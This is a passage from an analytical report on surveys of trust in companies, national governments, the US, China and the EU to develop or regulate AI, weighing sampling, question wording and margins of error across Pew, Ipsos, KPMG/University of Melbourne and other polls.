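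Pew's questions avoid the ambiguity of "managing" AI in the 2018 survey, because they asked about companies as developers and users of AI and about the government as a regulator. But the two scores don't measure a preference between the two. Someone with equally little confidence in both may still strongly prefer government regulation to none.

The two questions also set different standards, because regulating AI "effectively" is mainly a matter of competence, while developing it "responsibly" is more a matter of motives. In Pew's longer follow-up interviews with 30 experts, an academic said that members of Congress seemed not to understand AI at all in their hearings, and doubted that they could bring in enough people who did. An expert at a private company thought that companies gave responsibility too little weight when deciding what to pursue and how quickly to release it. Similar percentages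 could therefore reflect different kinds of distrust, although two interviews cannot show how common either complaint is.

In Pew's survey, 60% of academics had little or no confidence that companies would act responsibly, compared with 39% of experts who worked at private companies. With roughly 670 academics and 210 people from companies, chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. People in industry may know more about how companies behave, or they may be reluctant to think badly of their employers. Researchers who distrust companies may also avoid working for them. The survey data cannot separate these explanations.

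Academics and experts at companies were closer in their views of the government as a regulator. Among academics, 56% had little or no confidence in it, compared with 48% of experts at companies, a gap about as large as the margin of error.

Pew found that 55% of experts lacked confidence in companies, but this figure depends on the mix of academics and industry experts it managed to reach, because the two groups answered differently. If the sample had contained equal numbers of each and nobody else, the figure would have been about 50%, which is not a clear majority.

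Although experts had little confidence in the government, 56% worried more that it would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 28% worried more that it would go too far. Among the public, the figures were 58% and 21%.

Both surveys ended before the November 2024 presidential election, so the answers about the government are the most likely to be out of date. Among the public, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. A Democrat was president at the time. Some of the gap may have reflected who was in office, and if so, it could have narrowed or reversed since. The shares with little or no confidence in companies were almost equal, at 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats. Pew did not report experts' answers by party.

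### Forecasts and concentrated power

Most other surveys of AI researchers have asked what they expect to happen, not whom they trust. The best known come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed researchers on the future of AI since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses.

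The main results are forecasts. For example, researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Even a forecast of the odds of a catastrophe does not show whom a researcher would want in charge of preventing it. The new round probably did not ask how far researchers trust particular organisations. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says that almost all its questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, and O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the 2023 survey for treating researchers as forecasters.

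Other recent studies come closer to the subject by asking about concentrated power, but the importance experts give it varies with the method. In UCL's survey, 3.9% of answers named it as the main worry. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on a study led by MIT researchers, who consulted 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025. From a list of 24 concerns, 23.5% of the experts chose the centralisation of power as one of their top three. Only weapons and cyberattacks were chosen more often, at 26.8%.

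Asking respondents to choose three items from a list produces higher figures than asking them to name one worry in their own words. If the experts had picked at random, each item would have received 12.5%. A list also reminds people of risks they might not have thought of. The panel included policy advisers and governance specialists, whose work makes them more likely to think about power than someone who develops image recognition software.

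Concentrated power came up even more in interviews with people close to the most advanced systems. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from universities and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They discussed what might happen if AI systems took over AI research and improved themselves faster and faster. Their most common concerns were concentration of power and rapid progress out of public view. The concern about power is unsurprising, since this scenario is one way a company could become the sole leader. Participants disagreed about how to govern such a process, and some thought certain remedies might be worse than the problem.

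Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, reports on the newest poll of researchers. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. Almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. With so few respondents, the margin of error would be about 10 points even if Cybernews had chosen them at random. The result also does not show who respondents think should impose a slowdown.

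### What AI company employees asked of the US government

Few of these surveys reached many people at the companies that build the most advanced AI. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its latest sample probably under-represents them, because their employers publish less and less at the conferences and in the journals from which it draws names. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that the views of AI researchers will become harder to study as more research moves into companies that have reasons to keep it secret.

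On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that they wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, not an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). Thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counted 1,224 signatories a day later and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

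The letter has more than twice as many names as the 2019 survey had respondents, but the organisers of a letter collect only the names of people who agree, whereas survey researchers choose whom to ask and record how many refuse or disagree. If 3,000 employees had seen this letter and considered signing, the original signatories would be 38% of them, and if 10,000 had, they would be 11%. Either way, readers could not tell whether the others opposed the letter, had doubts about one sentence or never got round to signing.

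Signing was also public, whereas survey respondents can usually expect their names to stay private. Some employees may have signed because their managers had, and others may not have signed for fear of annoying theirs. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that researchers at his company had helped shape the letter. This makes it harder to separate the employees' opinions from their companies' positions.

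The letter is still good evidence that a substantial number of people inside these companies want governments to help create a way of slowing AI development. They could want this without trusting the US government. Some might turn to it only because no company can make its rivals slow down, and some could be asking for an international effort because they do not want the US to control the tools alone. The signatories seem to see a legitimate role for governments, but the letter does not show how well they expect governments to perform it.

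TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports on another letter, in which nearly a thousand employees urged the two companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen restrictions on how it can use AI. Such a protest is unsurprising given machine learning researchers' low trust in the US military in 2019. But employees who were happy to work with the military had no reason to sign, so the letter cannot show whether they were a minority.

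## Universities, firms and governments rated in 47 countries

Most of the surveys described so far covered Americans or people who work on AI. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 members of the public in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. They asked how much confidence people had in universities, healthcare institutions, big technology companies, other businesses and their own government to develop and use AI in the public interest. Their results do not cover militaries, foreign governments or international bodies.

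### Sample and funding

Nicole Gillespie and Steve Lockey of the University of Melbourne led the design, data collection and analysis. The university and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, funded the research, and Gillespie and colleagues say the university team worked independently. KPMG has a commercial interest in the subject. In the University of Melbourne's announcement of the results, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, KPMG's global head of AI said that people want assurance over AI systems and mentioned the firm's work for clients in this area.

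KPMG's interest is most relevant to a question about what would make people more willing to trust an AI system. Of the eight safeguards listed, assurance by an independent third party was the least popular, at 74%, while the others scored between 82% and 86%. The survey therefore showed no special demand for outside auditors.

Between 1,001 and 1,098 people in each country completed the questionnaire online. They belonged to panels supplied by the research company Dynata, and in most countries the sample matched the adult population on age, gender and region to within 5 percentage points. This makes them similar to the quota samples described earlier. Gillespie and colleagues removed respondents who answered too fast or failed attention checks, which should have reduced the number of bogus positive answers.

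The samples are least representative in the emerging economies, where respondents tended to be better educated than the general population. In India, 87% of respondents had a university degree, as did 82% in Egypt, compared with 56% in the US and 43% in New Zealand. Respondents in China, Egypt and Nigeria were also more urban than the general population. Each country had about 1,000 respondents, so Costa Rica counts as much as India in the overall percentages. These percentages are therefore not estimates for the world's population.

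### Confidence in five kinds of organisation

Respondents rated their confidence in each kind of organisation "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public" on a five-point scale (very low, low, moderate, high or very high). The question covered both developing and using AI, but not regulating it. As in the 2018 survey, respondents had first read about everyday uses of AI, such as writing text and spotting credit card fraud, so few were probably thinking of advanced AI.

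The table divides the countries into 30 advanced and 17 emerging economies, following the International Monetary Fund's classification. The emerging group includes China, India, Nigeria, Brazil and Poland. "Low" and "high" include the "very low" and "very high" answers.

| Organisation | Economies | Low | Moderate | High | Moderate or high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutions | Advanced | 15% | 35% | 50% | 85% |
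| | Emerging | 12% | 30% | 58% | 88% |
| Healthcare institutions | Advanced | 22% | 37% | 41% | 78% |
| | Emerging | 20% | 33% | 47% | 80% |
| Big technology companies | Advanced | 36% | 34% | 30% | 64% |
| | Emerging | 16% | 29% | 55% | 84% |
| Commercial organisations, such as banks and retailers | Advanced | 40% | 37% | 23% | 60% |
| | Emerging | 25% | 36% | 39% | 75% |
| The country's government | Advanced | 42% | 32% | 26% | 58% |
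| | Emerging | 35% | 26% | 39% | 65% |

Universities ranked first in both the advanced and the emerging economies, as they had among Americans in 2018, when they tied with the military. Healthcare institutions came second in the advanced economies, 14 points ahead of big technology companies. In the emerging economies, technology companies led healthcare institutions by 84% to 80%, and by a wider margin among people with high confidence.

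Governments came last in both groups, although in the advanced economies more people had high confidence in governments than in commercial organisations. Opinion of governments was more divided in the emerging economies, where 39% of people had high confidence in their government and 35% had low confidence. The same share, 39%, had high confidence in commercial organisations, but only 25% had low confidence in them.

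Confidence in companies differed far more between the two groups of countries than confidence in other institutions. The gap was 20 points for big technology companies and 15 for commercial organisations, but only 7 for governments, 3 for universities and 2 for healthcare institutions. These uneven gaps suggest that people in emerging economies were not simply giving more positive answers to every question.

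Gillespie has suggested that people in emerging economies trust AI more because it offers them greater relative benefits and opportunities. More of them reported benefits from AI (82%, compared with 65% in advanced economies). They may credit technology companies for these benefits, which would explain why the gap between emerging and advanced economies is large for the firms that supply AI and small for hospitals.

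Part of the gap could instead reflect who took part. Across the whole survey, younger people, graduates and people with high incomes trusted AI more, and the emerging economies' samples overrepresent these groups. The differences between countries remained when Gillespie and colleagues adjusted for age and education, but this adjustment depends on having enough people with less education to compare. Only about 8% of the Indian respondents, roughly 80 people, had no education beyond secondary school, and less educated people who join an online panel may have unusual views about technology. The adjustment also did not cover income or living in a city.

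### Differences between countries

Countries within each of the two groups differ widely, which the group averages don't show. The next table compares six countries. Gillespie and colleagues plot most countries' confidence scores on a chart without numbers, so some entries are the ranges they give for several countries together. A dash means they give neither a figure nor a range. The last column shows the share of people who thought existing laws and safeguards were adequate to make AI safe.

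| Country | Moderate or high confidence in own government | Moderate or high confidence in big technology companies | Existing safeguards are adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 65–90% | Over 90% | 69% |
| India | 65–90% | Over 90% | 73% |
| Saudi Arabia | 65–90% | Over 90% | 68% |
| United States | 33–50% | 46–60% | 29% |
| France | – | 60% | 32% |
| New Zealand | – | 46% | 23% |

Whether an economy is advanced or emerging is a poor guide to how people rate their government. In 13 countries, at least half of respondents had low confidence in it. Nine of these were advanced economies, including the US, Japan, Italy and Spain, and four were emerging ones: Argentina, Colombia, Hungary and Romania. That is 30% of the advanced economies and 24% of the emerging ones. Norway and Singapore, both advanced economies, were in the same 65–90% range as China, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab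 Emirates. (People in authoritarian states may also hesitate to criticise their government in a survey.)

France and New Zealand are not among the 13 countries, which suggests that most people there had at least moderate confidence in their government to develop and use AI. However, in a separate survey of New Zealanders, Ipsos (2025) found that only half trusted the government to regulate AI responsibly.

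KPMG (2025) reports that American workers had less confidence in even the most trusted organisations than the average for all adults in advanced economies: 76% against 85% for universities, and 72% against 78% for healthcare providers. It also reports that 43% of workers had low confidence in "commercial and government", which is hard to reconcile with the finding that at least half of Americans had low confidence in their government. The 43% may be an average for the two kinds of organisation, so it is not a usable figure for either.

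People in different countries probably had different technology companies in mind. Gillespie and colleagues give Apple, Meta, Google, Huawei, OpenAI and Tencent as examples. A respondent in Shanghai may have been thinking mainly of Tencent, and one in Auckland of Google or Meta. Near-universal confidence in "big technology companies" in China is therefore weak evidence that Chinese people would accept an American company as the single leader in AI, and it does not show that Indians would accept a Chinese one.

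### Who should regulate AI

70% of respondents thought AI regulation was necessary, 17% thought it was not and 13% were unsure. India was the only country without a majority in favour, at 48%. Gillespie and colleagues then asked people how far they agreed that AI should be regulated in each of five ways. They had randomly assigned each respondent to think about AI in general or about one of three uses: generative AI, healthcare, or decisions on hiring and promotion.

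| AI should be regulated by | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| International law and regulation | 76% | 15% | 9% |
| Industry, government and existing regulators together ("co-regulation") | 71% | 17% | 12% |
| The government, existing regulators or both | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| The industry that uses or develops AI | 65% | 17% | 18% |
| A dedicated, independent AI regulator | 64% | 21% | 15% |

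A majority in every country supported international law, from 60% in the least favourable to 86% in the most. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people may recognise that AI services cross borders and that many come from companies based abroad. The result is some of the best evidence that the public would accept international rules on AI, but the question did not specify who would write or enforce them. Someone could support a treaty that each country enforced in its own courts but reject one that gave a new agency the power to inspect AI laboratories, and both would count as international law. The 76% figure also does not measure trust in the United Nations, which respondents did not rate.

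These percentages also do not rank whom people trust, because respondents could agree with more than one statement. The percentages add up to 345%, so the average respondent agreed with about 3.5 of the five statements. At least 41% must have agreed with both international law and regulation by industry, since 76% and 65% add up to 141%. A person could reasonably hold both views. They might want a treaty to ban the most dangerous uses of AI, their government to enforce it, and companies to check their own products before selling them. Respondents did not have to say which arrangement should prevail if they conflicted, and those who somewhat agreed count the same as those who strongly agreed.

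The ranking also depends on whether one compares agreement or disagreement. The independent regulator came last in agreement, but more people disagreed with regulation by industry. The independent regulator also received the most neutral answers, perhaps because many countries had no such body for people to judge.

Finally, people can want an organisation to regulate AI without expecting it to do so well, as Pew's results for the American public suggest.

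### What people knew about existing rules

Across the 47 countries, 83% of people were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. Some of them may have been right that none existed, because several governments had not yet passed a law specifically about AI, although older laws on privacy or consumer protection often applied to it.

Awareness of a relevant law ranged from 5% in the Czech Republic to 49% in China. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's country summaries, which include one for China (2025), put awareness at 41% in India and 6% in New Zealand. People in the European Union were no more likely to know of a relevant law than people in other advanced economies, even though the EU's AI Act had entered into force in August 2024. The Act's first obligations did not apply until 2 February 2025, after the survey had ended, so awareness may have risen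 since.

Many people judged the rules without knowing what they were. 43% thought that existing laws and safeguards were adequate, but only 17% knew of any. Even if everyone who knew of a law thought it adequate, about 26% of respondents must have been satisfied with rules they could not identify. Their answers may reflect a general feeling that someone is in charge, or that AI is not very dangerous. Dissatisfaction may not reflect knowledge of the rules either. In New Zealand, 23% thought the safeguards were adequate and 81% wanted regulation, but hardly anyone could have been comparing the country's actual policies with better ones.

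On legitimacy, the survey therefore measures support for broad kinds of regulation more than acceptance of any existing regime, because someone who has never heard of an AI law cannot have accepted a body's authority to enforce it.

### Whether regulation creates trust

People who thought AI regulation was adequate also tended to have more confidence in organisations to develop and use AI in the public interest. The correlation was 0.51, which is fairly strong for survey answers. Differences in one view can statistically account for about a quarter of the variation in the other.

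Better regulation could increase trust in AI companies, because it is easier to rely on a company that would pay a heavy fine for cheating. But trust in companies could also affect how people judge regulation. Someone who already trusts Google may think light rules are adequate because they see little for the rules to prevent. India fits this second explanation quite well. There, 73% of people thought the safeguards were adequate, and a majority also thought there was too much AI regulation.

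A third factor could produce both answers. Some people trust institutions in general and would tend to think well of both companies and laws. Others may choose the upper end of any scale. Differences between countries could have a similar effect. If people in one country give high scores on both questions and people in another give low scores on both, the pooled data will show a positive correlation even if the two answers are unrelated within each country. The survey data show some of this pattern. China, India and Saudi Arabia scored high on both the adequacy of safeguards and confidence in technology companies, while the US, France and New Zealand scored much lower on both.

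Gillespie and colleagues describe "institutional" factors as the strongest driver of trust, though they warn against inferring causes because everyone answered all the questions at one time. The ranking comes from a statistical model that estimates how several attitudes are related at once. In the model, a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) in the institutional factor is associated with a rise of 0.62 standard deviations in trust. The corresponding figures are 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge of AI and −0.08 for perceived risks.

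This result leaves open whether regulation creates confidence in organisations, because the institutional factor combines that confidence with the belief that safeguards are adequate. The model also predicts trust in AI systems, not in organisations. A better test would be to describe a new AI law to a random half of respondents and then ask everyone how much they trust AI companies. Researchers could also survey the same people before and after a law takes effect.

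### Changes since 2022

An earlier round, in late 2022, surveyed different people in 17 of the 47 countries just before the release of ChatGPT. Gillespie and colleagues compared answers to the questions used in both rounds. They left out people who had been assigned to think about generative AI, because the 2022 survey did not include it.

In both rounds, 71% of people thought regulation was necessary. The average rating of existing safeguards also stayed at 4.0 on a seven-point scale, but ratings changed in individual countries. In Germany, the share who thought the safeguards were adequate fell from 41% to 31%, while South Korea's average rose from 3.4 to 4.0. Over the same period, people became more worried about AI and less willing to rely on it. Greater worry did not increase demand for regulation, perhaps because most people already wanted it.

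It is less clear whether confidence in organisations changed, because the wording of the question changed. According to the University of Queensland and KPMG's *Trust in artificial intelligence* (2023), the 2022 survey measured confidence in organisations to "develop and govern" AI, and 37% of Australians had no or low confidence in technology companies to do this. In the later survey, at least 40% of Australians had low confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI. Confidence may have fallen, but people may also have less confidence in "big" technology companies than in technology companies in general.

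The earlier question also covered national defence forces. Between 79% and 81% of Australians had moderate or high confidence in them, in universities and in international research organisations, so the military's high standing in American polls was not unique to the US. The later survey's results do not include the military, so they do not show whether that confidence has lasted or how many other countries share it.

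## Trust in the United States, China and the European Union across 25 countries

In early 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how far they trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country to regulate AI. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) published the results that October in *How People Around the World View AI*. The 47-country survey covered people's own governments but not foreign ones.

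### The question and the samples

Pew asked people how much they trusted each of the four "countries and organizations to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". They could answer "a lot of trust", "some trust", "not too much trust", "no trust at all" or "not sure".

As in Pew's 2024 survey, the word "effectively" makes this mainly a question of competence. A respondent might expect China to enforce its AI rules effectively and still strongly dislike their purpose. Outside the US, Pew had earlier described AI as technology that learns to do things people typically do, such as recognising speech, so probably few respondents were thinking of advanced AI.

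Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries outside the US between 8 January and 26 April 2025, an average of about 1,180 per country. It surveyed people by phone in 13 countries, face to face in 10 and through a randomly recruited online panel in Australia. In the US, 3,605 members of Pew's own panel answered the trust question between 24 and 30 March. A second US survey, of 5,023 people in June, covered awareness of AI and feelings about it. The margin of error is about 2 percentage points for the US and roughly 3 points or more elsewhere.

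Pew selected its samples at random, whereas the 47-country survey relied on people who had volunteered for online panels. This matters most in countries such as India, where Pew interviewed people in person and so could reach those who rarely go online. Low response rates can still bias a random sample, and the cumulative rate in the US, which takes account of everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out, was only 3%. Pew also did not survey China, so the results show what people elsewhere think of China as a regulator but don't include Chinese views of the US, the EU or China itself.

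### How the three powers compared

The table gives medians across the 25 countries. Each figure may come from a different country, so the rows may not add up to 100%.

| Regulator | A lot of trust or some | A lot of trust | Not too much trust or none | No trust at all | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 17% | 32% | 10% | 12% |
| European Union | 53% | 12% | 34% | 12% | 15% |
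| United States | 37% | 10% | 48% | 19% | 11% |
| China | 27% | 8% | 60% | 34% | 13% |

Nearly the same share of people trusted each of the three powers a lot. The EU did better because more people had some trust in it and fewer had none, so its lead suggests mild approval more than enthusiasm. Greece, an EU member, was the only country where a majority distrusted the EU. Majorities distrusted the US in 12 countries and China in 16.

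Nine of the 25 countries Pew surveyed are EU members, which may have raised the EU's score slightly. Median trust in the EU was 54% in those nine countries and 48% in the other 16. In the 15 countries that remain when the US is also excluded, where all respondents were judging the three powers from outside, the medians were 53% for the EU, 41% for the US and 32% for China.

The order of the medians is therefore the same, but in eight of the 15 countries outside the EU and the US, more people trusted the US than the EU to regulate AI: Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and South Korea. The US led by only 4 points in Argentina and Kenya. The EU led by 19 to 29 points in Australia, Canada and the UK.

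### Where majorities trusted the United States or China

The next table shows the share of people in ten countries who had a lot of trust or some trust in each regulator.

| Country | Own country | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| Israel | 72% | 54% | 70% | 22% |
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| Hungary | 56% | 56% | 56% | 43% |
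| Indonesia | 74% | 58% | 54% | 64% |
| United States | 44% | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Japan | 41% | 43% | 41% | 7% |
| Greece | 22% | 38% | 37% | 34% |
| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% |
| Mexico | 50% | 35% | 24% | 38% |

Majorities trusted the United States in seven countries: the five above 50% in the table, plus Kenya (62%) and South Korea (58%). In South Africa, exactly half trusted it. Majorities trusted China in Nigeria, Indonesia, Kenya (61%) and South Africa (57%). Majorities trusted the EU in 13 countries, eight of them outside the EU. In ten countries, including France, Japan, Brazil and the US itself, none of the three had majority trust.

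Being a military ally of the United States did not reliably predict whether a country's people trusted the US to regulate AI. Among its allies, 67% of Australians, 66% of Turks and 56% of Canadians distrusted it, while South Koreans mostly trusted it. In Japan, 41% trusted the US, 32% did not and 27% were unsure. Rivalry with China was more consistently associated with distrust of China. Americans and Japanese were among the least trusting of China, and 51% of Indians distrusted it.

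More people trusted China than the US in Mexico (by 14 points), Indonesia (10), Turkey (9), South Africa (7) and Argentina (4). China's 1-point lead in Italy was too small to be meaningful. Even so, 52% of people in Turkey distrusted China, and more people in Mexico distrusted it than trusted it.

The share of people who trusted their own country to regulate AI ranged from 89% in India, where 71% had "a lot" of trust, to 22% in Greece. Only trust in China varied more, from 79% in Nigeria to 7% in Japan. Majorities trusted their own country in 16 of the 25 countries. Greeks, Kenyans and Nigerians trusted each of the United States, China and the European Union more than their own country. Among Greeks, even China was 12 points ahead of Greece.

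The survey question did not specify whether the United States, China or the European Union would be regulating AI within its own borders or for everyone. A Nigerian who trusts the United States may expect it to keep American AI companies honest, which would benefit Nigerian users, without wanting American officials to decide what Nigerian companies can build. High trust in a foreign regulator is therefore only weak evidence that people would accept it as the single global leader in regulating AI.

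### Who trusted each power

In 15 countries, people on the ideological right were more likely than those on the left to trust the US. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted it, compared with 15% on the left, and in Spain the figures were 45% and 21%. Turkey showed the opposite pattern, with 16% on the right and 30% on the left. Trust in the EU tended to be higher on the left. In the Netherlands, for example, 85% of people on the left and 61% on the right trusted it.

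The same division appears in Europe between supporters of right-wing populist parties and other people. Only 43% of people with a favourable view of Alternative for Germany trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78% of other Germans. The gap was 21 percentage points for the Sweden Democrats and 14 for France's National Rally. Supporters of such parties generally trusted the US more than other people in their countries did. This may be because they liked the Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, or because they disliked regulation from Brussels, but the results don't show which mattered more.

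In 19 countries, younger adults trusted China more than older adults did. In Spain, 54% of people under 35 trusted it, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over, and in the US the figures were 19% and 9%. In several of these countries, older people were more likely to say they were unsure, which accounts for part of the gap. Younger people also trusted the US more in 10 countries, which suggests that some of the pattern is not specific to China. Trust in the EU was instead higher among people with more education. In the UK, 67% of people with education beyond secondary school trusted it, compared with 49% of those without.

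In the US, 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican trusted the country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. Republicans had been the more sceptical party in Pew's August 2024 survey, when Joe Biden was president. The question wording also differed ("the U.S. government" in one survey and "the United States" in the other), but the change of president is a more plausible explanation for the reversal. Poushter and colleagues also found that, in most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were more trusting than other people.

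### AI policy or general opinion of a country

People who viewed a power favourably were more likely to trust it to regulate AI, and this was the strongest pattern in the results. It held for China in all 25 countries, for the US in all 24 countries surveyed outside the US, and for the EU in nearly every country. Among Turks, 57% of those with a favourable view of the US trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. The figures were 55% and 21% for Turks' views of China, and 61% and 17% for Poles' views of the EU.

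Many respondents could not have been judging AI policy, because they barely knew what AI was. In India, 46% said they had heard or read at least a little about AI, 35% had heard nothing and 19% did not answer. Since 89% trusted India to regulate AI, at least 43% of Indians trusted their country to do so but did not say they had heard of AI. In Kenya, at least 14% trusted the United States to regulate AI but did not say they had heard of it. People who have heard of AI may not know much about the rules either. In the 47-country survey, Europeans were no more likely than people in other advanced economies to know of an AI law, so the EU's high score probably does not reflect opinions of its AI Act.

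But general liking can't fully explain trust, since 43% of Turks who viewed the US favourably did not say they trusted it to regulate AI. Trust also varied with attitudes to AI itself. In Greece, 62% of people who were more excited than concerned about AI trusted the EU to regulate it, compared with 30% of those who were more concerned. The figures for trust in Greece itself were 51% and 16%. Excited people also tended to trust the US and China more, perhaps because they expect less to go wrong and so consider almost any regulator adequate.

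It can also be reasonable to judge how a government would regulate AI from a general opinion of that government. Someone who knows nothing about AI policy but has watched a government handle a pandemic or a banking crisis has some evidence of how competent and honest it is. A record of regulating AI would be better evidence, but most countries had little of one in early 2025.

A survey could better separate general opinion of each power from trust in its AI regulation by asking the same people how much they trust it to regulate several things, such as medicines, aircraft and AI. If the scores were nearly identical, the AI question would provide little information specific to AI. If the EU scored well on AI but not on medicines, people would have to be basing their answers on more than their general opinion of the EU. Without such a comparison, the safest reading is that Pew measured general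 opinion of each power, influenced somewhat by how people feel about AI. A war or trade dispute could then change a power's score even if its AI policy stayed the same.

### Ipsos on people's own governments

The polling firm Ipsos asked 23,216 adults a similar question about their own governments between 21 March and 4 April 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of data on AI, gives the results for 30 countries. An average of 54% said they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Singapore was highest at 81%, followed by Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand. The United States was lowest at 31%, just below Japan and Hungary.

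The average of 54% is almost the same as Pew's median of 55% for people's own country, but this agreement is misleading. The surveys often disagree about particular countries:

| Country | Pew: trust own country to regulate AI effectively | Ipsos: trust own government to regulate AI responsibly |
|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 65% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 76% |
| Germany | 70% | 49% |
| Canada | 64% | 40% |
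| Hungary | 56% | 33% |
| Mexico | 50% | 67% |
| United States | 44% | 31% |
| Argentina | 33% | 61% |

Across the 21 countries in both surveys, the correlation between their figures is only about 0.3, so one accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in the other. Opinion had little time to change between the surveys, and in the US, Pew's fieldwork fell entirely within Ipsos's.

Wording probably explains some of the disagreement. Pew's "your country" can bring to mind courts, civil servants and scientists, while Ipsos's "your government" may suggest the politicians in power. A Hungarian who disliked the ruling party in 2025 could have trusted the country and not the government. But this should make Ipsos's figures lower everywhere, and in Argentina and Mexico they were much higher. Pew's "not sure" option cannot fully explain the gap in Argentina either. Even if the 23% of Argentines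 who chose it had all said they trusted their country, Pew's figure would have been 56%, still below Ipsos's 61%.

In Ipsos's survey, Americans trusted their government on AI less than people in any other country did, a finding highlighted in Stanford HAI's summary. But in Pew's survey, Greece, Argentina, Brazil, Italy and Japan scored below the US. Both surveys suggest that fewer than half of Americans trusted their own authorities to regulate AI, and that most Indians and Indonesians trusted theirs.

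Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* also concludes that people are more likely to trust governments than business on AI. It compares the 54% who trusted governments to regulate AI with the 48% who trusted that companies using AI would keep their data safe, but these are different tasks.

### Newer evidence from 2026

Pew Research Center does not appear to have repeated its question on trust to regulate AI. Its June 2026 survey of Americans about the global development of AI covered whether the US or China is ahead, how important it is for the US to lead and whether AI will affect inequality between countries. A 2026 survey by Ipsos and Google, which Stanford HAI also describes, covered priorities instead of trust. On average, 58% of people thought it more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI, while 41% thought it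 more important to protect industries through regulation.

However, general opinion of the US and China has shifted. Pew Research Center interviewed people in 36 countries between 8 February and 13 May 2026. Its *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026) reports that views of the US had already worsened in 2025, as Donald Trump's second term began. According to News Times' *New survey finds decline in trust of US among key allies* (2026), a median of 23% had confidence in Trump to do the right thing in world affairs, compared with 34% for Chinese President Xi Jinping and 43% for French President Emmanuel Macron.

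Trust in a country to regulate AI was closely tied to general opinion of that country in 2025, so the 10-point gap between the American and Chinese medians may well have narrowed. But confidence in a president is not the same as trust in a country's regulators, and the 36 countries are not the same set as the 25. A loss of trust in the US could also narrow the gap without any gain for China. According to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025), the race to lead in AI had in effect narrowed to these two countries, and many people trusted neither to regulate it.

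## Whom Americans would let run the most capable systems

Most people in the international surveys were probably judging how organisations would handle everyday AI, but two American surveys from 2025 asked directly about advanced AI. Sargent and colleagues asked whom people would trust to run it. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports on a survey about who should decide whether to build it. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology.

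### The question and its seven answers

Sargent and colleagues surveyed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025. They first asked how important it was for "a responsible entity" to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, which they described as rivalling or exceeding human capabilities. Of the respondents, 48% rated this 10 out of 10, and 78% rated it 6 or more. The wording made it hard to disagree, since few people would object to someone responsible keeping AI safe.

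A later question began "As increasingly capable AI systems are developed…" and asked "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" Respondents had to choose one of seven answers, which appeared in random order:

- the US government
- private firms
- a public-private partnership
- a multinational partnership
- a foreign government
- no oversight necessary
- none of the above

"None of the above" was the most common answer. Among people who chose one of the other six options, more than half chose one of the two partnerships. Sargent and colleagues describe support for private firms and the US government as "moderate".

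These facts imply that more than a fifth of all respondents chose "none of the above". If only 20% had, the two partnerships would have shared more than half of the remaining 80%, or over 40% of all respondents, and at least one of them would have come first with more than 20%.

The two partnerships together were chosen by a majority of the respondents who picked one of the six answers other than "none of the above". Among all respondents, neither partnership led, and each was the choice of a minority. Whether the two together outnumbered "none of the above" depends on how many people chose it. If 30% did, the partnerships had more than 35% between them and were ahead, but if 40% did, their combined share could have been as low as about 30%, which would have put them behind.

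It is also unclear how respondents understood the options. Sargent and colleagues had in mind a public-private partnership in which the government issues licences, while technology companies, universities and public laboratories run the systems together, but respondents chose from short labels. Some may have taken "a multinational partnership" to mean the US and its closest allies, and others a body that included China.

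### What "none of the above" meant

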